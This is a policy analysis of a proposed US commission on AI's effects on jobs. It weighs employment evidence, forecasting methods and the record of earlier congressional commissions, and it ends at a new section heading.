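Customer service representatives are one occupation in the SOC system, but they work for insurers, banks, electricity companies, retailers and specialist contact centers. Suppose that in five years AI could help with 60% of their work, employers use it for half of that, and it halves the time those tasks take. Staff time per customer query would then fall by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%.

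That is a fairly cautious assumption. In a study that SIEPR describes, an early AI assistant helped agents at a large call center resolve 15% more issues, which is equivalent to spending 13% less time on each one.

The number of jobs also depends on the number of queries. If answering them becomes cheaper, a company might offer phone support to customers it now sends to a website. Economists call this response the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose, for simplicity, that staff time is the only cost of a query and that companies pass on the whole saving. If *s* is the fraction saved and *e* the elasticity, the share of jobs that remains is (1 − *s*) to the power (1 − *e*). The table gives the change in jobs for three levels of adoption and three levels of demand.

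| Share of suitable work for which employers use AI | No extra demand (*e* = 0) | Some extra demand (*e* = 0.5) | Strong extra demand (*e* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −6% | −3% | +3% |
| 50% | −15% | −8% | +8% |
| 90% | −27% | −15% | +17% |

The same technology could therefore remove more than a quarter of these jobs or increase them by a sixth. Faster adoption makes the loss or gain larger, but only the demand response determines which one occurs. With an elasticity of 1, the number of jobs would not change, however much companies used AI. New work would add jobs in every case. If employers hired one person to supervise the AI for every 20 representatives they originally had, a 15% loss would become a 10% loss.

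Suppose representatives make up 60% of staff at contact centers, 15% at property insurers and 5% at electricity distributors. The occupation's range of −27% to +17% would then translate into a change in total employment of −16% to +10% at contact centers, −4% to +3% at insurers, and about −1% to +1% at electricity distributors.

Even these ranges are too narrow. They are based on the assumptions that all three industries adopt AI equally fast and that AI affects no other workers in them, though an insurer also employs claims adjusters, underwriters and programmers. An insurer might also replace its call center with a contractor, which would move jobs from one NAICS code to another. The commission would then have to decide whether AI was the reason.

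### Young workers in exposed jobs

Better evidence about AI's effects so far could narrow some of these assumptions. The best-known evidence comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026, at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared workers of the same age.

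Among people aged 22–25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%.

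The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people into exposed occupations, not because young workers left or lost their jobs at a rising rate. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use Anthropic's Claude to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to assist their own work. Interest rates or remote work alone cannot easily explain this pattern, which is the study's best evidence that AI is involved.

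The weakest point is education, because exposed occupations employ more graduates and something other than AI may have hurt graduates in these years. Without any adjustment, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. After Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for each occupation's share of graduates, the difference halved to about 9 points. After they also allowed for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They point out that education could be a rival explanation or the route by which AI has its effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. They present their results as descriptive facts and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

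In their summary of the August revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened*, they add that the gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. They also acknowledge that estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

### The argument about timing

Critics object that the decline began too early for AI to have caused it. According to the Brookings review, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) found in *Looking for the Ladder* that job postings in exposed occupations started to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March of that year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked.

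Government records support part of both accounts. In the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) examined workers aged 22–24 in detailed industries within each state. In the most AI-exposed fifth, their employment fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mostly because hiring fell. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy. The drop in hiring was also immediate, which makes it hard to attribute to AI, because few employers could have reorganized their work around the chatbots of late 2022 within a few months.

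Meng and Chen raise another difficulty by applying the same exposure scores to earlier downturns. In the recent period, young workers in exposed industries fell about 16% behind, after adjusting for what happened to older workers and in other industries. In the equivalent periods after the 2001 and 2008–2009 recessions, they fell about 15% and 18% behind. Generative AI cannot explain those earlier gaps. One apparent difference is that older workers in exposed industries also lost ground in those recessions, whereas this time their employment seems to have held up.

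AI probably accounts for some of the young workers' gap by mid-2026, because the gap has grown as AI has improved and is largest where people use AI to automate. But the evidence does not show how much of the gap is due to AI, which the commission would need to know.

### Little change overall

Studies of the whole workforce have found much smaller effects on jobs. According to SIEPR, unemployment among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022, slightly less than the 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years but well below the 9% that Senator Warner cited. According to Brookings, the mix of occupations has changed about as fast as it did after computers and the internet arrived in offices.

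The Budget Lab at Yale, a research center that tracks AI and jobs, likewise found no clear decline in exposed occupations relative to others. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reviews several similar studies that found the same.

For the Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard asked 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations whether they used chatbots, and linked the answers to monthly government records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after ChatGPT's release. Two years on, they could rule out average effects on earnings of more than 2% in either direction. *Large language models, small labor market effects*, a University of Chicago page on the study, reports that the same holds for early-career jobs. Denmark has also lost early-career jobs in exposed occupations, but firms that adopted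 AI did not drive the losses.

This is strong evidence about the first two years of chatbots but much weaker evidence about 2026, because the records end in December 2024 and AI systems have since become far better at long tasks. Comparing users with nonusers can also miss effects on the whole market. For example, if all firms stopped recruiting because they expected AI to do junior work soon, users and nonusers would be affected equally.

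### Why these findings can all be true

A large change in employment for a small group barely affects the total. Workers aged 22–25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the more exposed occupations. Even if AI caused the entire gap between the two groups, it would have reduced total employment in the sample by only about 1%, over a period when employment grew by 6%. Someone who is never hired as a programmer may also stay in college or take a restaurant job, and so never appear in the unemployment figures for programmers.

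The national surveys are also too imprecise to rule out much. In their study of null results, Meng and Chen note that American workers used generative AI for only 4.1–6.3% of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported that it saved them 1.4–2.2% of all their working hours. If employers had turned every saved hour into job cuts, employment would have fallen by about 0.36% for each 1% of working time spent using AI. When Meng and Chen reran the Budget Lab's comparison on household survey data, they could not rule out a fall of up to 0.39%, so job cuts on that scale are consistent with the data.

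A result that looks like "no effect" is therefore consistent with no job losses, but also with employers having used all of the saved time to cut jobs. The calculation needs strong assumptions, including that every occupation responds to AI in the same way, but it shows why the commission could not treat a null result as a forecast of no effect.

Layoff counts alone do not establish AI's effect on jobs. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million layoffs and discharges in the US in a typical month. SIEPR suggests that some of the announced cuts were really meant to free up cash for AI investment or to undo over-hiring from the pandemic. The count also leaves out people whom companies decided not to hire, who seem to be the larger group.

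### How earlier forecasts turned out

Official forecasters have had trouble predicting even total job growth, which is easier than predicting AI's effect on each industry. In 2007 the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the United States would add 15.6 million jobs between 2006 and 2016, but it added about 5.5 million. The main reason was the 2008 recession. The bureau's method does not try to predict recessions, because it assumes an economy close to full employment in the target year. The error of about ten million jobs averages roughly 10,000 per six-digit industry. In many industries, an error of that size could easily hide the effect of AI.

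Forecasts of automation have a worse reputation, partly because people misread them. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. The country has since added more than 20 million jobs. Frey and Osborne were estimating what machines might become able to do and did not try to predict how many jobs would disappear, but many people treated their figure as a forecast of job losses. People could easily misread an industry table from the commission in the same way.

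Studies of which jobs could move abroad and of how industrial robots affect employment have also given inconsistent results, according to *Labor market impacts*, a summary of Massenkoff and McCrory's paper. Forecasts can also underestimate change. SIEPR notes that firms invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, but measurable economic gains did not appear until the late 1990s. A ten-year forecast based on the first few years of data would have missed most of the change.

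This evidence suggests that forecasts of AI's effects should come with a range, and that somebody should check them afterwards. It doesn't prove that forecasting is hopeless.

### The forecasts in the Great American AI Act draft

The discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan takes that approach. It would require the Labor Department to choose at least 15 occupations for which a closer study of AI would be especially valuable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, or another body the department chose, would forecast employment in each of them every year.

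Each forecast would be a prediction interval, normally running from the 20th to the 80th percentile. For example, the bureau might forecast between 2.1 and 2.9 million jobs for customer service representatives in four years. This would mean a 60% chance that the number falls within that range, a 20% chance that it is lower, and a 20% chance that it is higher.

| | Commission's interim report | Forecasts in the draft |
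|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Change in jobs due to AI | Total jobs |
| Coverage | Every six-digit industry, about 1,012 | At least 15 occupations |
| Years ahead | 5 and 10 | 2, 4 and 8 |
| Uncertainty | A "level of confidence" | Usually a 20th–80th percentile range |
| Updates | None required | At least yearly |
| Scoring | None required | Published, with comparison to simpler forecasts |
| Money | Part of $5.25 million | $18 million authorized through 2030 |

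The department would have 120 days after official data came out to publish a score for each forecast. It would have to use a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they publish what they believe. A forecaster who made every range very wide to be safe would score badly. The department would also check calibration, or whether about 60% of outcomes fell inside the ranges. Forecasters would have to publish their methods and show how their results compared with a benchmark, such as a continuation of the past trend.

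The number of forecasts is also more realistic. Fifteen occupations at three dates make 45 forecasts a year. If the yearly reports met their deadlines, four would come out before the program ended, and the full $18 million would provide about $100,000 per forecast. The commission would have about $2,600 per industry estimate if it spent its whole budget on them.

The National Science Foundation would run a separate prize competition, with $6 million, for outsiders to forecast measures such as AI adoption, changes in employment by occupation and AI-related layoffs over short periods. It would publish new questions and score old ones at least every six months. Short-term questions are useful because they soon show which forecasters are accurate. Academics, companies and amateurs could win prizes, but not federal employees acting in their official role.

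The forecasts must leave out future recessions, wars and pandemics unrelated to AI, and the department would have to try to adjust the scores if one occurred. Someone would then have to judge how many customer service jobs a recession had eliminated, which brings back the problem that scoring was supposed to avoid. Fifteen occupations are also a small sample for testing calibration, especially because one unexpected advance in AI could make most of the forecasts wrong at once.

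The schedule would also make the eight-year forecasts hard to score. Forecasting would stop five years after enactment and scoring after ten. The first report would be due about 14 months after enactment, so its eight-year forecasts would reach their target date in the tenth year, leaving little time to collect data and publish scores. If later reports came at their deadlines, their eight-year forecasts would reach their target dates after the scoring duty ended. Extending that duty by four years would fix this at little cost.

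### What a single estimate could add

The commission's estimates would be harder to check than the draft's, even in principle. S. 4046 calls for the difference between how many people work in an industry and how many would have worked there without AI. In 2032 anyone will be able to look up the first number for property insurers, but not the second. Two commissioners could disagree by 50,000 jobs and never find out who was right. For the same reason, a "level of confidence" would tell readers how sure the commission was of its figures, but they could never test it.

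Expert forecasts also differ too widely for five months of work to narrow the gap much. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted that AI could push unemployment to 20%, whereas the economist Daron Acemoglu expects modest productivity gains over decades. The evidence from 2022 to 2026 does not rule out either outcome, because it mostly describes weaker systems that people used for a small part of their working time.

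A single table of forecasts could do some harm. For example, it might show jobs falling by 6% in an industry that employs many of a community college's graduates, with "low confidence" in a note at the front. The college might close the course that trains them, even though the same method would have shown a 3% rise if it had assumed slightly stronger demand. Newspapers and lobbyists would have even less reason to repeat the note.

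The commission could still usefully calculate AI's effect on jobs in all 1,012 industries under several sets of assumptions about adoption and demand, as in the customer service example, and publish the spreadsheet so that others could change the numbers. Much of that work is mechanical once the occupation matrix exists. Readers would learn which industries depend heavily on exposed occupations and which assumptions most affect each industry's result. This approach would also fit Liya Palagashvili's advice at the July 2026 Senate hearing, reported by Roll Call, that measurement should be "resilient across several possible futures".

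The commission could also use its subpoena power to collect evidence that outside researchers cannot get. For example, it could ask 20 large employers of customer service staff how many queries AI now handles, whether total queries have risen, and how many people they plan to hire next year. The answers would provide direct evidence on adoption and demand, the two assumptions that changed the example's result from −27% to +17%. A careful study of five or six occupations using this kind of evidence would be more useful to Congress than 2,024 separate numbers, and the commission might just have time to finish it.

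S. 4046 would still require the 2,024 numbers, so it would be better to amend it before reintroduction. Obernolte could replace the industry estimates in the House commission bill with the scored occupational forecasts in the draft. But the draft's first forecasts would be due about a month after the commission's final report, which is another reason to give the commission a later deadline.

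## Have earlier commissions changed the law?

Congress could ignore the commission's recommendations. Senator Warner's model is the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, often cited as one of the most successful of its kind, as Rundle noted. Congress turned 25 of its proposals into law within ten months, but most of those cost little, and few people in either party objected to their aims. Commissions on taxes and benefits have usually failed, although one on Social Security succeeded when the program was about to run short of money.

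### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in August 2018, in the annual defense authorization act, to propose a strategy against serious cyberattacks. Warner and Rounds closely copied its membership. Party leaders chose ten members, dividing the picks as in S. 4046, according to KNLV Radio. Four of the ten were sitting legislators, and four senior officials brought the total to fourteen. The commission could spend $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission* (2020). It reported on March 11, 2020, about nineteen months after Congress created it, whereas S. 4046 allows thirteen months.

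The report made 82 recommendations. Senator Angus King of Maine, an independent and a co-chair of the commission, told a hearing that August that the commission had turned 57 of them into draft legislation (Senate Armed Services Committee, *The Findings and Recommendations of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission*, 2024). Senator Joe Manchin, then a Democrat, said that without those drafts much of the work "might already be collecting dust on someone's shelf". He argued that writing a bill forces people to think an idea through, and that many commissions give Congress recommendations too vague to use. Rounds, who chaired the hearing, said the Armed Services Committee had put 11 of the recommendations into its version of the next defense bill.

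Legislators on the commission had offered dozens of amendments to that bill (FCW, 2020). President Trump vetoed it, but the Senate completed the override on January 1, 2021. The law enacted 25 of the commission's 52 legislative recommendations, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank (FDD, 2020).

The new law did less than one might expect from the number of recommendations it included. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2021) listed and briefly described the 27 provisions that contained its 25 recommendations. Going by those descriptions, 15 ordered a study, review, plan or strategy, and another extended the commission's term. The other 11 created or changed offices, powers and programs. The most important put a National Cyber Director in the White House, and the co-chairs thanked Rounds for getting it into the final bill. None of the 27 raised a tax or changed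 anyone's benefits.

### How many of the 82 recommendations lasted?

The commission closed at the end of 2021 but continued as a nonprofit with a smaller staff, according to CPO Magazine's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission*. This successor, CSC 2.0, reports each year what has happened to the original recommendations. The figures below are numbers of recommendations, calculated from the percentages in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025).

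| Year | Implemented | Nearing implementation | Less advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 | 11 | 53 |
| 2022 | 25 | 23 | 34 |
| 2023 | 33 | 23 | 26 |
| 2024 | 39 | 26 | 17 |
| 2025 | 29 | 28 | 25 |

The usual claim that Washington carried out more than three-quarters of the recommendations by 2024 combines the first two columns, which total 65 of 82, or 79%. Fewer than half were fully implemented. In 2025 the combined figure fell to 70%, and the number fully implemented fell by about a quarter. Press accounts that describe a slight slip understate this decline. Ma and Montgomery also write that more than three-quarters of a longer list of 116 recommendations are implemented or nearly so, but the two largest groups in their chart add up to only 68%.

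A recommendation counts as implemented if it "was included in legislation that has been passed" or in an executive order, or if someone took "other definitive action". This measures adoption but not whether anything became more secure. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission acknowledged this in its *2021 Annual Report on Implementation* (2021), which called implementation "only the very first step". Government Technology reported that the commission's senior director, Laura Bate, separately warned of a gap between the letter and the spirit of the recommendations.

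Four of the 25 recommendations enacted in January 2021 show how wide that gap can be. FDD's *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (2024) still listed them among its ten priorities for the next Congress and administration. One was a single federal center for cyber defense, but the 2021 law had only ordered a report on it. The others concerned cyber insurance, the role of the National Guard and plans to restart the economy after a disaster.

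The reversals of 2025 suggest that a statute protects an office better than it protects the office's budget. The Biden administration had revived a center that combined intelligence on cyber threats, and the director of national intelligence announced its closure in August 2025. The National Cyber Director, a post created by statute, survived the change of president, and the Senate confirmed a third holder that same month. But Ma and Montgomery describe deep cuts to the main civilian cyber agency and to the State Department's cyber bureau, both of which exist by law. If the AI commission recommended a training program, the program would be vulnerable to similar cuts because it would need money every year.

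Congress was also unwilling to create the single cybersecurity committee that the commission wanted in each chamber. Five years later, Ma and Montgomery found "no appetite" for the idea. The commission had got proposals through several committees, but their overlapping jurisdictions remained.

### The automation commission of 1964–66

The closest precedent in subject is the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which Congress created in August 1964 after a decade of persistent unemployment. During that decade, some people feared that machines would eventually eliminate nearly all jobs. Congress asked the commission to identify the industries, occupations and regions where workers were most likely to lose jobs over the next ten years, and to recommend legislation.

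President Lyndon Johnson appointed the fourteen members and the Senate approved them. They included three union leaders, the economist Robert Solow and Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM, but no sitting legislators. Watson took part in the discussions but dissociated himself from every recommendation about computers, because IBM sold them. That was a sensible way to use an expert with a conflict of interest. The ethics clause in S. 4046, read literally, would bar such an expert.

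*Technology and the American Economy*, the 1966 report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, found that output per hour had grown 3.2% a year since 1947, up from 2% in the decades before. The commission saw no evidence that, with adequate public policies, technology would outrun the growth of demand in the next ten years. It blamed the high unemployment of the 1950s and early 1960s on slow economic growth. It argued that technology helps determine which workers lose their jobs, while the growth of total output determines how many people are unemployed and for how long.

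That conclusion has held up well. Unemployment reached 8.5% in 1975, but that followed an oil shock and a severe recession. The distinction is still useful for AI because it explains how young programmers could be in trouble while national unemployment barely moved. The forecast is weaker evidence about AI because AI might also do much of the new work that growth creates.

The proposals went far beyond retraining, and their later history is mixed:

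| Proposal in 1966 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Government as employer of last resort for the long-term unemployed | Congress paid for temporary public jobs under laws of 1971 and 1973, then ended them in the early 1980s |
| An income floor for every family | The House passed a version in 1970, but it died in the Senate |
| A fully federal employment service | States still run it |
| Fourteen years of free public education | Never enacted nationally |
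| A study of insurance for workers' pensions | Congress created federal pension insurance in 1974 |

The commission deserves little credit for the laws that did pass, because they came five or more years later, under another president, and each had other causes. The members also disagreed about how far government should go. The union leaders wanted national economic planning, while the engineer Philip Sporn thought that even a permanent citizens' body to discuss national goals would threaten a free society.

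Timing hurt the commission too. Unemployment was about 5.0% when Johnson signed the bill and 3.8% when the report came out in February 1966, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014). The members insisted that the issues were as urgent as ever, but people had begun to worry about inflation instead. The AI commission could have the same problem if it reports during a strong job market.

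### When Congress promises a vote

An expedited procedure can stop Congress from simply ignoring a report. The best example is the closure of military bases, which had been nearly impossible because every base had a legislator to defend it. From 1988, Congress let a commission without sitting legislators settle the list. Butler and Higashi (2018), in *Redesigning the Budget Process*, describe the steps:

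1. The Defense Department proposed which bases to close.
2. The commission reviewed the list and approved it by a simple majority.
3. The president accepted or rejected the whole list.
4. The closures went ahead unless both chambers of Congress passed a resolution against them.

The last step shifted the burden from supporters of closure, who needed no further votes, to opponents, who had to pass a resolution that the president could veto. Members of Congress could still vote to save their own bases, knowing they would probably lose. Five rounds closed more than a hundred major bases, and savings reached about $12 billion a year.

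This worked because legislators already agreed that the country had too many bases. They needed help choosing which to close and resisting the temptation to exempt their own. No comparable agreement exists on taxing AI. In 2010, Congress tried a similar approach to Medicare costs, creating a board whose proposals would take effect unless Congress stopped them. No president ever filled the board, and Congress abolished it in 2018.

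A milder procedure guarantees only that Congress will vote. In return, legislators tend to require broad agreement among a commission's members, and two commissions on budgets and benefits fell short. The Medicare commission of 1997 needed 11 of its 17 members to get its plan onto a fast track and won 10. The fiscal commission of 2010, led by Alan Simpson and Erskine Bowles, needed 14 of 18 to get the vote that the leaders of both chambers had promised, and won 11.

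The plan to cut deficits by $4 trillion would almost certainly have failed in Congress even without the 14-vote threshold. Under a simple majority, it would have gone to Congress with the support of members from both parties. But when the House voted in March 2012 on a budget modeled on the plan, the budget lost by 382 to 38. Butler and Higashi conclude that Democrats could not support cuts to benefits and Republicans could not support higher taxes. Because of the threshold, this disagreement stopped the plan before it reached Congress. Butler and Higashi still credit the commission with influencing the spending caps that Congress passed in 2011.

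A simple-majority threshold can get a report published, but a report backed by only one party gives the other no reason to support the bills that follow. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission had six members appointed by Democrats and four by Republicans, the same split that S. 4046 would produce in 2027. The six Democratic appointees approved its report in a party-line vote, according to Just Security. By then, Congress had passed its main response to the crisis, the Dodd–Frank Act.

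### Do sitting legislators help?

The fiscal commission is evidence against the idea that legislators on a commission will carry its proposals through Congress. Twelve of its eighteen members were members of Congress, and they split six to six on its report. The other six voted five to one in favor. Max Baucus, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, and Dave Camp, who was about to chair Ways and Means, both voted no. Even if the commission had approved the report, it would have gone to two tax committees whose chairmen opposed it.

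Jordan Tama, a political scientist who studies commissions, argues that the most effective ones tend to consist of prominent Democrats and Republicans who no longer hold office, because they are freer to compromise. Tama's main example, in Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*, is the unanimous September 11 commission.

The Commission on Evidence-Based Policymaking, which Congress created in 2016 to improve the use of government data, also had no sitting legislators as members. Its fifteen members agreed unanimously on 22 recommendations in September 2017. The commission's sponsors, House Speaker Paul Ryan and Senator Patty Murray, introduced a bill within weeks. It became law in January 2019 and included about half of the recommendations. The law required agencies to appoint officials responsible for data and evaluation. It left out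 a more ambitious proposal for a national service to link data between agencies, and Congress later authorized only a trial version of that service.

Two powerful sponsors evidently pushed for this commission's recommendations in Congress, as King and his colleagues did for the Solarium Commission's. Recommendations need someone in Congress who wants them to pass and has the standing to negotiate, whether or not that person wrote them. Warner and Rounds could do this without sitting on their commission, although, unlike Ryan, neither leads a chamber.

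The National Security Commission on AI, which also had no sitting legislators, had more success getting recommendations into defense bills than getting the money it asked for. Congress created it in the same 2018 act as the Solarium Commission, with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as chair. Congress wrote a number of its recommendations into defense bills, especially those on how the Pentagon should organize and hire for AI. Its largest request was to raise federal spending on non-defense AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. Rounds and three other senators endorsed that figure in 2024, but Congress has appropriated nothing close to it.

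### How the proposed commission compares

| Commission | Sitting legislators | Route to a vote | Large taxes or benefits at stake? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, 1964–66 | 0 of 14 | None | Yes | Few close matches in law, years later |
| Social Security, 1981–83 | 7 of 15 | Ordinary bill, with funds running out | Yes | Main proposals passed |
| Base closures, 1988–2005 | None | Automatic unless blocked | No | Over 100 major bases closed |
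| Fiscal, 2010 | 12 of 18 | Vote promised if 14 agreed | Yes | Missed the threshold |
| Evidence, 2016–17 | 0 of 15 | Bill from its sponsors | No | About half enacted |
| Solarium, 2019–21 | 4 of 14 | Defense bill | No | 25 of 82 enacted in ten months |
| AI and national security, 2018–21 | 0 of 15 | Defense bill | Research money | Reorganization passed, most money did not |
| S. 4046 | 4 of 10 voting | None | Yes | |

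The proposed commission would have a membership like the Solarium Commission's, but its subject is much closer to the fiscal commission's. It would have no promised vote on its proposals and no bill that obviously suits them. Its simple-majority rule makes a report likely, at least under one-party control, but does not make a law likely.

Follow-up is another weak point. Congress extended the Solarium Commission to the end of 2021 so it could review what happened to its recommendations, and private money has funded the work since. The AI security commission also has a successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, whose action arm endorsed S. 4046. If the bill became law in March 2027, the jobs commission would close by the end of July 2028, months before Congress usually finishes the defense bill in December.

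### Does success on cybersecurity carry over?

The argument for copying the Solarium Commission is that its structure built trust by having experts and legislators work together for over a year. King, who believed this, told the 2020 hearing that he had "no idea of the party affiliation" of the ten members from outside Congress, and that nobody had made a partisan remark in more than thirty meetings.

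But the lack of partisanship may have had more to do with the subject. Both parties want fewer successful cyberattacks, and they disagree mostly about which agency should do what. On unemployment insurance they disagree about the goal itself, since many Republicans worry that generous benefits keep people out of work and many Democrats think current benefits are too low. Experts can estimate how much longer people stay unemployed when benefits rise, but senators would still have to decide how much of that increase to accept in order to spare families hardship.

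The defense bill would also be less useful for this commission's proposals. Rounds noted that several Solarium proposals fell outside his committee's jurisdiction and had to wait for the Senate floor, and Manchin called it "extremely hard" to get such amendments past several committees. Adding a new payroll tax would be even harder, because the Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House and the tax committees guard their jurisdiction. Recommendations on AI education or jobs data would fit much more easily.

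The Social Security commission of 1981 is the best evidence that a commission can succeed on taxes and benefits. President Reagan set it up under Alan Greenspan when the program was nearly unable to pay full benefits to 39 million people. The commission approved a package of tax increases and benefit cuts by 12 votes to 3. A bill based on that package then passed the House by 282 to 148 and the Senate by 88 to 9, with no expedited procedure. Robert Dole, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, was a member of the commission and helped broker the deal.

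According to Butler and Higashi, the compromise succeeded because everyone accepted that the situation could not continue, and because both Reagan and the Democratic Speaker, Tip O'Neill, backed it. An earlier commission on Social Security, which reported in 1981, had neither advantage, and Reagan largely ignored it. The Medicare commission lost its urgency when the budget moved into surplus.

AI has no such deadline. The Social Security fund's balance was visibly falling, whereas economists still dispute how much of the drop in young people's employment is due to AI. Tama (2011), in *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, drew on a database of commissions and more than 200 interviews and found that commissions are most valuable during a crisis, when policymakers must act but cannot agree how. Tama (2012), in *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, also hypothesized that commissions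 have more impact if the executive branch creates them or if their mandate is narrow. S. 4046 would create a congressional commission with a very broad mandate, and there has been no crisis so far.

The Solarium Commission shows that a commission can change the law without a crisis. King described its purpose as "to be the 9/11 Commission, without 9/11". If unemployment jumped in 2029, bills written in 2028 could still save Congress months, even if Congress had ignored them at first. That is probably the best hope for the Economy of the Future Commission's proposals on benefits, but they would need to be specific enough to use.

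### Why success rates mislead

The success rate of past commissions is a poor guide to this one. A statutory commission needs the support of both chambers and usually the president, so it tends to exist only where there is already some agreement. The political scientist Lawrence Becker, whom Butler and Higashi cite, found that Congress was most willing to delegate when the subject was narrow, the costs fell on particular places and the timing suited legislators. Without these conditions, Congress may not create a commission. In January 2010 the Senate failed to pass a bill to create the fiscal commission, with 53 votes for it and 46 against, and President Obama had to set it up by executive order.

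Some laws would also have passed without a commission. The defense bill that enacted the 25 Solarium recommendations contained about 50 other cyber provisions that came from Congress, so legislators were already ready to act on the subject. Nobody knows how many of the commission's proposals they would have adopted anyway.

The bias can also make commissions look less effective than they are. Leaders sometimes create a commission to postpone a question they cannot settle, as Tama acknowledges, and its failure then shows how hard the question was. Counting recommendations is also misleading, because ordering a study counts as much as creating a national income floor.

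Congress has often accepted commissions' proposals for new offices, better data and further studies. It has seldom accepted their proposals to raise taxes or change benefits, except under the pressure of a deadline. On that basis, the AI commission would have a fair chance of getting its ideas on education and measurement into law, but a poor chance with its ideas on taxes unless the job market worsened sharply.

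A few changes to S. 4046 would improve those chances. The bill could require the commission to deliver draft legislation, as the Solarium Commission chose to do. It could reserve two of the four legislators' seats for members of Senate Finance and House Ways and Means. It could also keep a small staff until the end of 2028. The commission itself could put its least disputed proposals in a separate bill, ready to be added to the annual defense act, so that a fight over taxes would not block them.

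## Do other panels already do this work?

Several other panels are already studying the questions in S. 4046. Warner and Rounds co-chair one of them, a task force on AI and work that named its members on March 10, 2026, the day before the bill was introduced, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project's *SCSP and NVIDIA Announce Members of Task Force on AI* (2026). The task force published its final report on December 2, while the bill was still in committee.

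### The task force that Warner and Rounds lead

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the nonprofit that grew out of the AI security commission, runs the task force with NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips. SCSP's president, Ylli Bajraktari, and NVIDIA co-founder Chris Malachowsky are the other two co-chairs. The seven remaining members include Erik Brynjolfsson, former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb and Chan Park, who heads OpenAI's policy work in the US and Canada. No member represents a union.

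The task force has pushed for a faster timetable than the bill's. Its *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report*, published by the Special Competitive Studies Project in May 2026, says the country does not have "the luxury of waiting for certainty". The Project's final report, *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, makes 19 recommendations that government, industry and others would ideally design or implement within 12–24 months. If the president signed S. 4046 on March 1, 2027, the statutory commission could take until April 2028 to make its own recommendations, about 16 months into that period.

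The task force found that AI has not caused mass unemployment. Entry-level hiring has stalled in some fields, but the causes are disputed, and AI's future effect on jobs is unclear. S. 4046 would address that uncertainty by requiring job estimates for every industry. The task force instead proposes that the government set measurable thresholds in advance and expand help for workers when the labor market crosses them.

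The choice of measure would matter a lot for triggers like these. An unemployment threshold could miss young people who never get a first job in an occupation. An employment threshold would need prompt figures, but the detailed official count of jobs by occupation comes out only once a year. The task force also wants a data partnership, led by the Labor Department and run by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, to combine records from companies, states and schools, and its triggers would probably not work well without something similar.

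The table compares the task force's recommendations with the commission's duties under the bill. The details on support for workers come from EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026).

| Subject in S. 4046 | What the task force recommends | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AI education | AI in school standards and graduation requirements, AI fluency for every college graduate, paid work experience as part of a degree | Answers the bill's question in detail |
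| Reskilling | Paid entry-level residencies, more earn-and-learn programs, portable Lifelong Learning Accounts, help with relocation | Answers it and adds relocation |
| Unemployment insurance | Changes to the system, AI-specific adjustment assistance, and triggers | Goes beyond unemployment insurance |
| Taxation | An AI Prosperity Fund, perhaps paid for partly with revenue from the AI sector | Does not choose a tax |
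| Competitiveness | Wider access to AI for students, small businesses and rural areas | Covers part of the subject |

The task force gives the most detail on education, where the two parties disagree least, and the least on taxes. Its fund would support training, job transitions and programs that help employers keep workers. Warner's own transition fund is similar, but his bill would pay for it by suspending a tax break for data centers. According to EconoTimes, the task force listed redirected workforce funds, AI-sector revenue and other government revenue measures as possible funding sources but specified no amount or mechanism.

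Rounds, a Republican, co-chairs a panel that included AI-sector revenue in its list of options. This does not show that he would vote for a levy, because it is one of several options and a co-chair need not agree with every line of a report.

### The Raimondo–Ryan commission

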